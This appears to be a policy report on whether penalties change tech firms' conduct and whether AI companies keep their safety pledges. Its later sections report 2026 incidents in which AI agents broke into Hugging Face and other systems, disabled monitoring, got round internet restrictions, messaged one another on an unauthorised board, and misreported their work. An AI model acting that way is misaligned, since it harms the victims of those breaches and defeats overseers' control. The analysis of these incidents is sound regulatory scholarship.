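No regulator was the first to discover the deception in any of these cases, which suggests that routine supervision was missing it. Current and former employees told the New York Times about Greyball about three years after Uber began using it. MacGann, the lobbyist whose messages appear throughout the Uber Files, said he had leaked the files. By then more than seven years had passed since the first raids, although Bloomberg had reported on a similar system in 2018. Volkswagen's software went undetected for about six years. Reuters obtained Meta's internal documents, and its wider reporting on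 the company won a Pulitzer Prize (The Pulitzer Prizes, *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*).

This makes the known cases a biased sample. They come from companies with employees willing to talk, products outsiders could test, or enough fame to interest a large news organisation. A smaller company with loyal staff could have done the same things without the public finding out. The known cases are also those in which secrecy eventually failed, so they probably make evasion look riskier than it is.

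If outsiders had a 10% chance each year of discovering a given scheme, about 59% of such schemes would still be secret after five years. The real rate is unknown, and nobody can calculate it from the discovered cases alone. For the same reason, nobody can use these cases to show that most companies deceive their regulators.

It would also be harder to expose an AI company the way road tests exposed Volkswagen. Anyone with a car and the right instruments can measure its exhaust, but outsiders can't test a model that its developer keeps for internal use.

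## Have fines and court orders changed technology firms' conduct?

Technology firms have changed their conduct more readily when a regulator or court could stop a product than when it could only fine them. Most fines have been small relative to the firm's revenue, and many came years after the breach or remain unpaid. In October 2026, a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay a much larger sum, $25 billion, but Meta says it will appeal.

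For a firm that cares only about money, a penalty deters a breach if

*p* × *F* > *G*

where *F* is the size of the penalty, *p* is the chance of having to pay it, and *G* is what the firm gains from the breach. Delay weakens the penalty. If a firm can earn 10% a year on money it hasn't yet paid, a $1 billion fine that comes ten years after the breach costs it no more than an immediate fine of about $386 million.

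*G* is usually the hardest of the three to estimate, because it depends on what the firm would have earned by obeying.

### What Meta expected scams to cost it

Internal Meta documents, which Reuters reported on in November 2025, estimate both the company's revenue from scam advertisements and the fines it expected. Meta had projected that about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. According to a November 2024 document, the scam advertisements with "higher legal risk" alone brought in $3.5 billion every six months. In another document, Meta treated fines as certain and expected them to reach up to $1 billion.

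One year of revenue from the riskier advertisements, $7 billion, is seven times the largest expected fine. But revenue overstates the gain, because advertising has costs and honest advertisers would have bought some of the space. Suppose 40% of the revenue is profit, which is roughly Meta's overall operating margin, and honest advertisers would have replaced half of it. The gain is then $1.4 billion a year, so even a certain fine of $1 billion would not deter Meta. (The true margin is probably higher, since showing one more advertisement costs almost nothing.)

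According to the documents, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers in the first half of 2025 also could not take actions that would lose Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million. That is less than 4% of what the riskier scam advertisements earned Meta in six months.

Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the 10% estimate was "rough and overly-inclusive" and counted many legitimate advertisements, but gave no corrected figure. He said the 0.15% figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit, and he denied that Meta acts only when forced. His objection to the 10% estimate is reasonable, but it doesn't affect the calculation above, which uses only the $3.5 billion figure.

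Meta could reduce the problem when it tried. In the second half of 2024, a special team cut the share of Meta's revenue from China that came from scams and other banned advertisements from 19% to 9%. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%. Stone said the team was always temporary and that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, had told staff to redouble their efforts everywhere.

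The threat of regulation had some effect. In October 2024, Meta executives proposed concentrating on countries where they feared regulatory action soon, an approach that would protect people mainly in those countries. Meta later planned to reduce the share of its revenue from scams and banned goods to 5.8% by 2027.

### Facebook and the FTC

A consent order is a settlement that binds a firm to specified conduct for years. Facebook, now Meta, accepted one in 2012 after the FTC accused it of deceiving users about who could see their data. The order barred further deception about privacy and required Facebook to run a privacy programme and have an outsider assess it every two years.

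According to Chopra's (2019) *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra*, Facebook was hiding privacy settings from its users again within months. In 2014 it promised to stop apps from collecting data about users' friends, but it let existing developers continue for at least another year, and some favoured ones until 2018. PricewaterhouseCoopers, the outside assessor, was evaluating Facebook's privacy programme while this went on. That is a bad sign for laws that rely on auditors paid by the companies they audit.

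One of the apps was a personality quiz. Only about 270,000 people installed it, but it collected data on roughly 87 million people, and the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained that data, according to CNA's *Judge orders Meta to pay US$25 bn to New Mexico*. The FTC opened an investigation after the press exposed this in March 2018. In July 2019 it voted three to two to settle with Facebook for $5 billion.

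*Statement of Chairman Joe Simons* (Simons, Phillips and Wilson, 2019) sets out the FTC majority's case. The penalty was about 9% of Facebook's 2018 revenue and 23% of its profit. The majority thought a court would have imposed far less, because the highest penalty any court had awarded in an FTC consumer protection case was $168 million.

Chopra objected that nobody had compared the $5 billion with what Facebook gained. When Google broke an FTC order, the agency had estimated the company's gain at $4 million and obtained $22.5 million, more than five times as much. Chopra thought Facebook's gain was probably well above $5 billion. He published no calculation either, but the claim is plausible. Facebook's revenue from 2012 to 2018 was about $167 billion, and $5 billion is 3% of that. If the deception made Facebook's business even a few per cent more profitable over those years, the penalty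 may have been smaller than the gain.

The other dissenter, Rebecca Slaughter, was not confident the settlement would show that "order violations are not worth the risk", according to ThinkProgress. MIT Technology Review's *Forget the fine* reports that Facebook's share price rose when news of the fine leaked, though that may mean only that investors had feared something worse.

The commissioners also disagreed about what the new order would achieve. Facebook had to create a privacy committee on its board, and Zuckerberg had to certify every quarter that the privacy programme complied, with criminal penalties for lying. The FTC could dismiss the outside assessor. Chopra objected that Facebook could still decide for itself how much data to collect, as long as it wrote down its reasons. He compared this to letting carmakers document the pros and cons of seat belts instead of requiring them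 to install seat belts. The American frontier AI laws leave a similar choice to the company.

The FTC also released Facebook and its executives from all claims that the company had broken the 2012 order before June 2019, including claims over breaches the agency hadn't discovered. Simons and colleagues defended such releases as bargaining chips, and argued that the FTC could impose only what it could win in court or negotiate. Their point about the agency's limited powers is fair, but a firm that expects a general release has less reason to report its own breaches.

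Meta says it has since spent more than $8 billion on its privacy programme. But in 2023 the FTC proposed barring Meta from using minors' data to target advertisements or train algorithms. It also proposed blocking new products until the assessor confirmed that the privacy programme had no weaknesses, according to MediaPost's *Court Revives Meta Challenge To Proposed FTC Privacy Restrictions*.

Meta sued, arguing that the FTC had no power to change the settlement by itself. The D.C. Circuit (2024), a federal appeals court, called the dispute the "third round" over Meta's consent orders. A later ruling let Meta's challenge go ahead. *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that on 12 November 2026 Meta's lawyer was still arguing to a judge that the court, not the FTC, had jurisdiction over the settlement. Simons and colleagues had predicted that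 anyone who departed from the order would probably be found out and corrected quickly.

### The judgments of 2026

New Mexico pursued Meta separately under its ordinary consumer protection law. In September 2026 a jury found nearly 44 million violations connected with Cambridge Analytica, each with a penalty of up to $5,000, according to TheWrap's *Meta Hit With $25 Billion Fine in Cambridge Analytica Privacy Case*. The maximum total was about $219 billion. The judge reduced this to $25 billion, or about $12,000 for each of the state's 2.1 million residents.

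Meta says it will win on appeal. It had asked for a cap of $3.45 billion, arguing that it never sold users' data and that the state hadn't proved anybody was misled, according to Business Today's *Meta faces $25 billion penalty in New Mexico privacy case* (2026). If the judgment survives, it will undermine the FTC majority's claim that litigation was likely to produce less than $5 billion. But the two cases involved different laws, and a federal judge in 2019 might well have been more cautious.

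Delay has reduced the effect of even $25 billion. Facebook knew by December 2015 that Cambridge Analytica had the data. Discounted at 10% a year, $25 billion in late 2026 is equivalent to about $9 billion in December 2015.

In August 2026 Meta also settled with 29 states over alleged harms to children, without admitting wrongdoing. Hunton's *Court Approves Meta Settlement With 29 States* (2026) puts the cost at about $12.2 billion over ten years, or up to $17.1 billion if certain conditions are met, including comparable safety obligations for other platforms. Other reports give different totals and numbers of states. The settlement blocks teenagers' accounts between midnight and 6 a.m. and limits them to two hours a day by default. These rules are much easier to check than a privacy review because parents can see whether Instagram opens on their child's account at 1 a.m.

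### Why European privacy cases went through Ireland

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the national authority in the country where a company has its main European base leads most cross-border cases against it. Google, Meta, Apple, Microsoft and TikTok all chose Ireland, which has low corporate taxes, so a complaint made in Vienna about one of them would usually end up in Dublin.

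| Case | Complaint or inquiry began | Decision | Months | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp, unclear privacy information | December 2018 | September 2021 | 33 | €225 million |
| Meta, legal basis for targeted advertising | May 2018 | January 2023 | 56 | €390 million |
| TikTok, transfers of data to China | September 2021 | May 2025 | 44 | €530 million |
| Meta, transfers of data to the United States | June 2013 | May 2023 | 119 | €1.2 billion |

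Ireland's Data Protection Commission had imposed more than €4 billion in fines by early 2026, over half the value of all fines under the GDPR. It had collected only about €20 million, or 0.5%, because a company that appeals doesn't have to pay until the Irish courts have ruled.

Other countries' authorities often found Ireland's regulator too lenient. It had proposed fining WhatsApp between €30 million and €50 million, but the European Data Protection Board, which brings the national authorities together, required changes that raised the fine to €225 million. Ireland's economy depends heavily on the companies its regulator supervises, although that alone doesn't prove the regulator favoured them.

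After the €390 million decision in January 2023, Meta changed its legal justification for targeted advertising and continued the practice without asking for consent. On 27 October the board ordered an EU-wide ban on doing so. Three days later, Meta announced that Europeans could either consent to targeted advertising or pay for a subscription. It had already said in August that it intended to ask for consent, so the ban may only have hastened the change.

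Meta's record €1.2 billion fine changed its conduct even less. The regulator also ordered Meta to stop sending Europeans' data to the United States, but the EU and the US government agreed on a new legal basis for these transfers before the deadline.

The EU has since reformed the procedure. From April 2027, authorities will normally have 15 months to investigate a cross-border case, plus another 12 if it is complex. These limits would have shortened every case in the table, but they don't apply to the courts, where most of the unpaid fines are held up.

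### Apple, Meta and the Digital Markets Act

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) is an EU law that sets competition rules for the largest platforms. The European Commission enforces it directly, so cases don't wait for the Irish regulator. The Commission opened investigations into Apple and Meta in March 2024 and fined them 13 months later.

The European Commission fined Apple €500 million for restricting app developers from telling customers about cheaper offers outside its App Store. The Commission's *Commission finds Apple and Meta in breach of the Digital Markets Act* (2025) explains that developers must be able to do this free of charge. The Commission fined Meta €200 million for making users choose between consenting to its use of their data and paying, a choice Meta had introduced after the privacy cases. An ad-free subscription cost €10 a month, according to Engadget's *Apple and Meta hit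 with first fines*. The Commission wanted Meta to offer a free version that used less of users' data.

The DMA allows fines of up to 10% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to Steptoe's *The Commission's First Noncompliance Decisions Under the DMA*. Apple's and Meta's fines were each about 0.15% of the company's yearly revenue. Apple said the Commission had unfairly targeted it despite the "hundreds of thousands of engineering hours" it had spent on compliance. Meta's Joel Kaplan accused the EU of trying to handicap successful American businesses, according to TRT World's *EU slaps Apple with $570M fine, Meta with $226M*. Both companies appealed.

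The fines were a smaller threat than the daily penalties that could follow. The Commission can charge a company up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day it continues its breach. For Apple the maximum is about $54 million a day, so after 11 days at that rate it would have owed more than the original fine. Apple changed its terms in June 2025, just as its 60 days to comply ran out.

But it is debatable whether Apple then complied in substance. Developers could link to outside offers, but Apple still took a commission on sales made through the links. Tim Sweeney, whose company Epic Games has long fought Apple in court, called this "malicious compliance". Apple could reply that the law guarantees developers only the right to tell customers, free of charge, about an offer. But if Apple can charge for the resulting sale, developers have much less reason to tell customers about the offer.

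In August 2026 Apple announced that it would change its European fees again from October, 31 months after its duties under the Digital Markets Act (DMA) began. *Apple caves on EU App Store fees to end the DMA fight* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Apple would drop its charge for each installation and reduce its commission on in-app purchases to 26%.

Meta's changes were also gradual. In November 2024 it introduced a free version that it said used less data, and at the end of 2025 it promised another change to the choice it gave users. In May 2026 the European Parliament asked for faster investigations, larger penalties and no deference to foreign governments, according to Punto Informatico's *Digital Markets Act*.

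Apple was more cooperative where the duty was specific. It redesigned the screen on which iPhone users choose a browser, let them delete Safari and made other default apps easier to replace. The Commission closed that investigation without a fine on the day it announced the other two decisions. It is easier to check whether users can delete Safari than whether a fee is fair, which lawyers can dispute for years.

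### Rules that held

In 2010, New York State banned most apartment rentals of under 30 days unless the host was present, but thousands of hosts ignored the ban because inspectors had to find them one by one. From September 2023, New York City required hosts to register and required Airbnb and similar sites to check each registration before processing a booking. Airbnb called this a de facto ban and sued, but lost.

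Airbnb had about 22,000 short-stay listings in the city that August. Within two months that number had fallen by more than 80%, according to independent counts.

A site that processes an illegal booking can be fined up to $1,500, far more than it earns from the booking. If Airbnb keeps 15% of a $600 booking, it earns $90, so the maximum fine deters it once the chance of being caught exceeds 6%. The real chance is much higher, since the city can check a site's bookings against its own register.

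The city's law ended most short-term rentals on Airbnb, but it was less successful at producing homes. Many hosts began offering stays of 30 days or more, and others moved to websites with fewer checks. There is little evidence that rents fell, and ending short-term rentals may not have been the best way to make housing cheaper.

In Britain, two Uber drivers, Yaseen Aslam and James Farrar, won a tribunal case in 2016 by arguing that they were workers, not independent contractors. Uber appealed three times, but in February 2021 the UK Supreme Court unanimously ruled for the drivers, which entitled them to the minimum wage and paid holidays.

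Uber at first said the ruling applied only to a small group of drivers. Less than a month later, it announced that all of its more than 70,000 UK drivers would receive holiday pay, a pension and a guaranteed minimum wage. It also set aside $600 million, mostly for past claims. Unlike in California, Uber could not use a ballot measure to overturn the law. But it paid the minimum wage only from the time a driver accepted a trip, although the court had also counted time spent waiting for one as work.

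The simplest case is the EU's common charger directive, adopted in 2022, which required new phones sold in the EU to have a USB-C port from 28 December 2024. Apple had argued that such a rule would stifle innovation, but it put the port on the iPhone 15 in September 2023, 15 months early, and sold that model worldwide. The EU had first tried a voluntary agreement in 2009, but Apple kept its own connector, so the change took 14 years.

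| Rule | What somebody can check | Where the firm cannot avoid it | What happens after a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York rentals | Whether a listing is registered | The booking site's payment system | The site can't lawfully take the booking |
| UK drivers' rights | What Uber pays each driver | The courts, and the licence Uber needs to operate | Thousands of claims and a risk to the licence |
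| EU common charger | Whether the phone has the port | The European market | The phone can't be sold |

In each case, outsiders could check whether the company was complying, and the company depended on something the authorities controlled. Breaking the rule also threatened the business, most directly in New York and the EU. The British case fits less well because it was never certain that Uber's licence would depend on drivers' pay. Three successes chosen with hindsight can't prove that these features are enough to change a company's conduct, but the 2012 Facebook order had none of them.

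### Are the AI fines large enough?

AI companies' revenue is growing so fast that any comparison will soon be out of date. Axios reported in September 2026, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was near $70 billion. Reuters reported in August, citing one source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion. Both figures are unaudited and project recent income over a full year, so the companies may not have earned that much in any 12 months.

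At those rates, the AI Act's 3% ceiling would be about $2.1 billion for OpenAI and just under $2 billion for Anthropic. But the Act uses turnover from the previous financial year, so the faster a company grows, the smaller the maximum fine is relative to its current revenue. OpenAI's annualised revenue was a little over $20 billion at the end of 2025, so a fine in 2026 could not much exceed $600 million, less than 1% of its reported current rate.

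California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which OpenAI would earn in under eight minutes. New York and Illinois can fine a company $3 million for a repeated violation, which OpenAI would earn in about 23 minutes.

Suppose OpenAI could release a model one month early by skipping part of its safety assessment, and the model increased revenue by 10%. On annual revenue of $70 billion, the extra month would bring in about $580 million. If half of that were profit, OpenAI would gain $290 million. A $2.1 billion fine would deter it if the chance of paying in full exceeded 14%. With a $600 million fine, the chance would have to exceed 48%. In California, even a company certain to be caught would still profit unless the state could prove at least 290 violations.

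The size of a penalty therefore depends heavily on how courts count violations. New Mexico's law allows at most $5,000 per violation, but the jury counted nearly 44 million violations. An AI company that misled millions of customers about safety could also face a count in the millions under ordinary consumer law. A missing risk report is more likely to count as one violation or a few.

Some AI duties are easy to check, such as publishing a framework or notifying the European Commission on time. It is much harder to check whether a company tested a model thoroughly.

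If a quarter of OpenAI's revenue came from the EU and depended on one model, a Commission order to withdraw that model would cost OpenAI about $48 million a day. The total loss would exceed a $600 million fine in 13 days. But the threat of such an order deters a company only if the company thinks the Commission would issue one.

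## Have AI companies kept the promises and rules they already have?

AI companies have kept many of the safety promises they made to governments, mostly the ones that were easy to keep. When keeping a promise could have slowed a company down, the company sometimes rewrote the promise or interpreted it narrowly. In 2026 companies also disclosed embarrassing failures, paused training and held back a finished model, though most of this followed an incident that was already public.

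### Scores for the pledges of 2023 and 2024

In 2023 the Biden White House persuaded 15 AI companies to make eight voluntary commitments, such as testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting unreleased models from theft and reporting models' limits. Apple joined in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence, up to the end of 2024, that each company had met them. The average score was 53%.

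At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, companies promised to publish safety frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), all from SaferAI, graded the 12 that had been published. They used 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

| Company | White House pledges met, on public evidence | Score for safety framework |
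|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% |
| Google | 77% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% |
| Meta | 67% | 21% |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% |
| G42 | Did not sign | 24% |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% |
| Magic | Did not sign | 11% |
| Naver | Did not sign | 10% |

The other White House signatories were IBM (53%), Salesforce (50%), Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI and Stability AI (37% each) and Apple (13%).

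In one column, Wang and colleagues measured whether companies had done what they promised, and in the other, Stelling and colleagues measured how much the companies had promised. A company could therefore follow its framework perfectly and still score 8% on Stelling and colleagues' measure.

The White House scores are probably too low in some places and too high in others. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to report anything publicly, so a company that did the work without publishing it got no credit. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on protecting model weights, but a company has good reasons not to publish details of its security. (The paper gives the average for this commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. The company scores it reports fit 17%.) Companies that make no audio or images, however, got full credit for marking AI-generated audio and images,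 which is worth 4 of the 30 points.

The scoring also took a lot of judgement. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 76% of the 480 decisions before discussing the rest. For example, Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents some abuse from being detected.

The scores can't show that the pledges changed anything. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, against 45% for the eight that signed two months later. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's practices already fitted the commitments better. The White House set up no way to monitor what companies did after signing. Its September 2026 accord is also voluntary.

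The framework scores have other weaknesses. Stelling and colleagues gave credit for describing a process, whether or not the process was any good, and deliberately set a demanding standard. SaferAI had also helped write G42's framework, which came third. The paper discloses this, but it is still a reason to discount that result a little.

Even so, some findings don't depend much on the exact grading. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many used words like "severe" without saying how to measure them. No company promised to let outside evaluators publish their results without interference. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median, so immature science can only partly explain the low scores.

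Six companies that made the Seoul promise had published no framework when the researchers checked: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.

Broader indices also show large gaps, but their rankings depend on what they count. AI Lab Watch, which assesses more than frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, whereas SaferAI put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, which uses 33 indicators, gave its highest grade in summer 2025, a C+, to Anthropic. The institute also organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI training, so it is not neutral.

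*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that companies' average transparency score fell from 58 to 40 out of 100 in a year. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Part of the fall may be due to changes in the index, which added new indicators and less open companies that year. The largest American developers scored in the middle. The researchers suggest that these companies want to avoid the embarrassment of a very low rank but have little to gain from a high one.

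### Late documents and rewritten promises

In 2025 several companies released models without the safety documents that outsiders expected at launch. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March and published its model card, a summary of the model's tests and limits, about three weeks later. Google told TechCrunch that the first release was "experimental". OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a safety report and said the model did not need one because it was not a frontier model. Both explanations are plausible, but each company decided for itself which releases needed a safety document at launch.

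xAI's record is harder to defend. It published a draft framework in February 2025, promised a finished version within three months, and took about six. The draft contained specific limits on what a model could safely do, and the final version dropped them. In between, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, despite having committed to share its test results. According to Stelling and colleagues, Grok 4's abilities on cybersecurity tests exceeded the limits in the draft.

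Anthropic's change drew the most attention. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first framework of this kind, the company had promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it replaced the policy and dropped the unconditional pledge to pause. Semafor and Transformer reported that, under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that stopping would not help anyone while rivals continued. The new policy also added published roadmaps and regular risk reports.

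Kaplan's reasoning may be right for one company, but it works badly as a rule for all of them. If every leading developer promised to pause only when it was well ahead, none of them would have to pause in a close race. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) makes the related argument that when one laboratory weakens its standards, the others face market pressure to follow.

Some revision is healthy, since a framework written in 2023 could hardly anticipate the models of 2026. But Stelling and colleagues found that companies often don't publish the change logs and reasons outsiders need to tell whether a revision strengthens or weakens a framework. *Silent Revision* (2026) proposes a way to track undisclosed changes. Its coding rules separate three commitments: what a company tests, what result crosses a limit, and what the company must then do. This helps because a company could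 keep its tests but quietly remove the consequence of failing them.

### The first allegations under SB 53

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has let the state seek penalties from a large developer that breaks its own framework. The first public allegation of a breach came within six weeks.

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, on 5 February. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says this was the first launch OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity, the lower of two danger levels in its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, argued that this level required extra safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety work, and that OpenAI hadn't put them in place.

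OpenAI replied that it had to add those safeguards only if a model also had long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work alone for long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability, but admitted that it had no definitive test for it. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report released with the model.

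OpenAI's position is weak even if its reading is correct, because a framework doesn't restrain a company much if the company can settle an ambiguity in its own favour on the day it releases a model. OpenAI could have amended the text beforehand. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

The Midas Project made a second set of allegations in September. In May, OpenAI had published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to meet its legal duties. The framework said OpenAI would assign each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories, including loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) says the safety reports for three later releases contained no such tiers. These were a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September.

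OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach. But the Midas Project said that framework has no assessment for loss of control.

The September allegation looks stronger than the February one because it depends less on interpretation. Anyone can read the three reports and see that the tiers are missing. But OpenAI may have assigned tiers privately, and a court would have to decide whether that was enough. If the state proved three violations, the maximum penalty would be $3 million.

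### A pledge to stop at "Critical"

OpenAI had also pledged to "halt further development" of a model that reached "Critical", the higher danger level, until the company had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. In cybersecurity, a model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, several safety experts argued that the models involved had reached this level. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, thought a plain reading of the definition supported this, but pointed out that it requires flaws "of all severity levels", which left OpenAI room to disagree. OpenAI didn't answer the question directly when Fortune asked (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models*).

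Constantin (2026) reported on 18 August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was revising the framework as Astra approached the Critical level. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* called Astra its first model at that level. The company began releasing it on 3 September, with stronger safeguards than before.

This doesn't show that OpenAI broke the pledge, because the pledge required a halt only until the company had specified suitable safeguards. But the pledge guaranteed little, since OpenAI decided when a model had reached the level and what safeguards were sufficient, and it was rewriting the rules while it made those decisions.

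### California's lawsuit

State officials reacted more forcefully to the Hugging Face attack than to the SB 53 allegations. In *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face*, dated 4 August 2026, state attorneys general wrote that OpenAI's failure to ensure safety posed "an imminent risk of substantial harm". Fifteen states joined the coalition, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

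California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in September and sued OpenAI on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) quotes him calling the attack "the predictable result of an internal culture" that puts growth ahead of safety. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising strict controls and constant oversight of its tests.

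Press accounts of the suit describe claims under the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, and don't mention SB 53. The older laws may suit the state better, because SB 53 covers only a narrow set of incidents and its main sanction is a fine. The state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

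The fines could be tiny compared with OpenAI's revenue. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 violations, one for each time OpenAI admits it lost control of its agents, the two named defendants would together owe $400,000. OpenAI takes in that much in about three minutes at its reported revenue rate. As in New Mexico's case against Meta, the total would depend on how the court counted violations.

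OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory has identified. Anthropic's incidents support him on that point, but a shared problem is not a defence to a claim that OpenAI misled people. No court has ruled on any of the allegations.

### How quickly companies reported the 2026 incidents

The incidents of 2026 test whether companies tell others promptly when something goes wrong. OpenAI says its agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, and said so publicly the next day.

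OpenAI took a week to understand the attack, and the victim went public before OpenAI did. Because OpenAI reported the attack quickly once it understood what had happened, the delay was more a failure of monitoring than of honesty.

Anthropic took longer to find its cases. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had entered three organisations' systems during tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency (2026). The earliest breach had gone unreported for at least three months. Anthropic found the cases by searching its own records. No victim had publicly accused it, so it might have been able to keep quiet.

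According to California's complaint, OpenAI's agents also reached non-public data on Australian government websites in June, a month before the Hugging Face attack. IBTimes UK doesn't say when OpenAI noticed this or when it told Australia. When OpenAI noticed matters to the lawsuit because the state alleges that the company ignored or missed earlier signs that its agents were escaping. If staff knew about the access in June, they had a clear warning. If they found it only when they searched old records after July, they had monitored the agents badly but hadn't ignored this warning.

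Reporting deadlines do little about this problem. SB 53's 15-day deadline runs from when the developer discovers an incident, so a developer that doesn't notice a breach for three months can still report it on time. The EU's AI Office has had the same difficulty and has learned of some incidents from the press.

A company that looks hard for its own failures can also end up worse off. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes Bonta calling the attack "only one of 80 known incidents", a figure that comes from OpenAI itself. The incidents are occasions when OpenAI lost control of agents in testing, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Bonta's complaint also cites OpenAI's own October report that agents used inside the company could disable monitoring. The state would have had much less evidence against a developer that had never checked.

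But OpenAI's openness has had limits. According to the complaint, as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, the company answered the state's subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. A company can choose what to include in a report it publishes but not what a subpoena covers, so it could easily share freely in its reports and still give little in response to subpoenas.

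### Pauses, a shelved model and outside reviews

In 2026, companies took several steps that slowed their work or cost them money, though no regulator required them to. In August OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks, as Axios reported, and delayed its largest planned training run until the end of the month. According to Constantin, OpenAI's new monitoring required about 20% additional computing. Anthropic halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

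In September OpenAI paused training on its most capable models after an agent got around its internet restrictions to question a public chatbot. Days later the company scrapped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained to the Wall Street Journal that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission (quoted in thezvi, *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*).

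The decision is good evidence that internal safety tests can stop a release. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI would give up a model its customers wanted, because people don't like software that misreports its own work, and Sam Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business. But OpenAI held the model back just after Anthropic had released a stronger one, when the commercial pressure to respond must have been considerable. OpenAI accepts in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its new requirements slow down releases.

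OpenAI also let outsiders investigate the Hugging Face attack and published their findings. METR's unflattering report described about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that nobody had authorised. A company interested only in its reputation would not have invited such a report. But OpenAI was free to refuse an investigation, and the next company to have such an incident may do so.

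Judging by this record, companies seem to police themselves best when a failure is already public and the remedy is temporary. They seem least reliable when they have to interpret an inconvenient promise before anything has gone wrong, as OpenAI did in February. Most of the record concerns OpenAI, though, which may be because it behaves worse than its rivals, or because it discloses more and watchdogs follow it more closely.

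It is too early to say whether companies obey binding rules any better than their own promises, because SB 53 and the EU's enforcement powers were both less than a year old in December 2026. California had no frontier AI law when xAI released Grok 4 without the documents it had promised. OpenAI could now be fined for its missing risk tiers if the attorney general brings a case and a judge agrees that the omission broke the framework.

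## What would make regulation faster or harder to avoid?

Legislators could keep AI rules current by setting a broad duty in law and letting an agency update the details. They could make the rules harder to avoid by stationing outside evaluators at the companies and giving officials the power to stop a release. Other industries have tried all of these methods, with mixed results. In 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies asked for several of them, which made some critics more suspicious of the ideas.

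### Updating rules without a new law

Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 requires employers to protect workers "so far as is reasonably practicable". Ministers and a regulator fill in the details, so Parliament doesn't need to pass a law for every new machine. Deaths of employees at work have since fallen by more than three-quarters, though part of the fall came from the decline of mining and heavy industry. An AI law could similarly require developers to keep catastrophic risk as low as is reasonably practicable, and let an agency decide which tests are needed.

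In 2024 the US Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, so an agency that stretched a broad duty to cover a new kind of model could lose in court years later. Congress can reduce this risk by stating in the statute that the agency may set and revise the details, as the FRONTIER Act would for safety frameworks.

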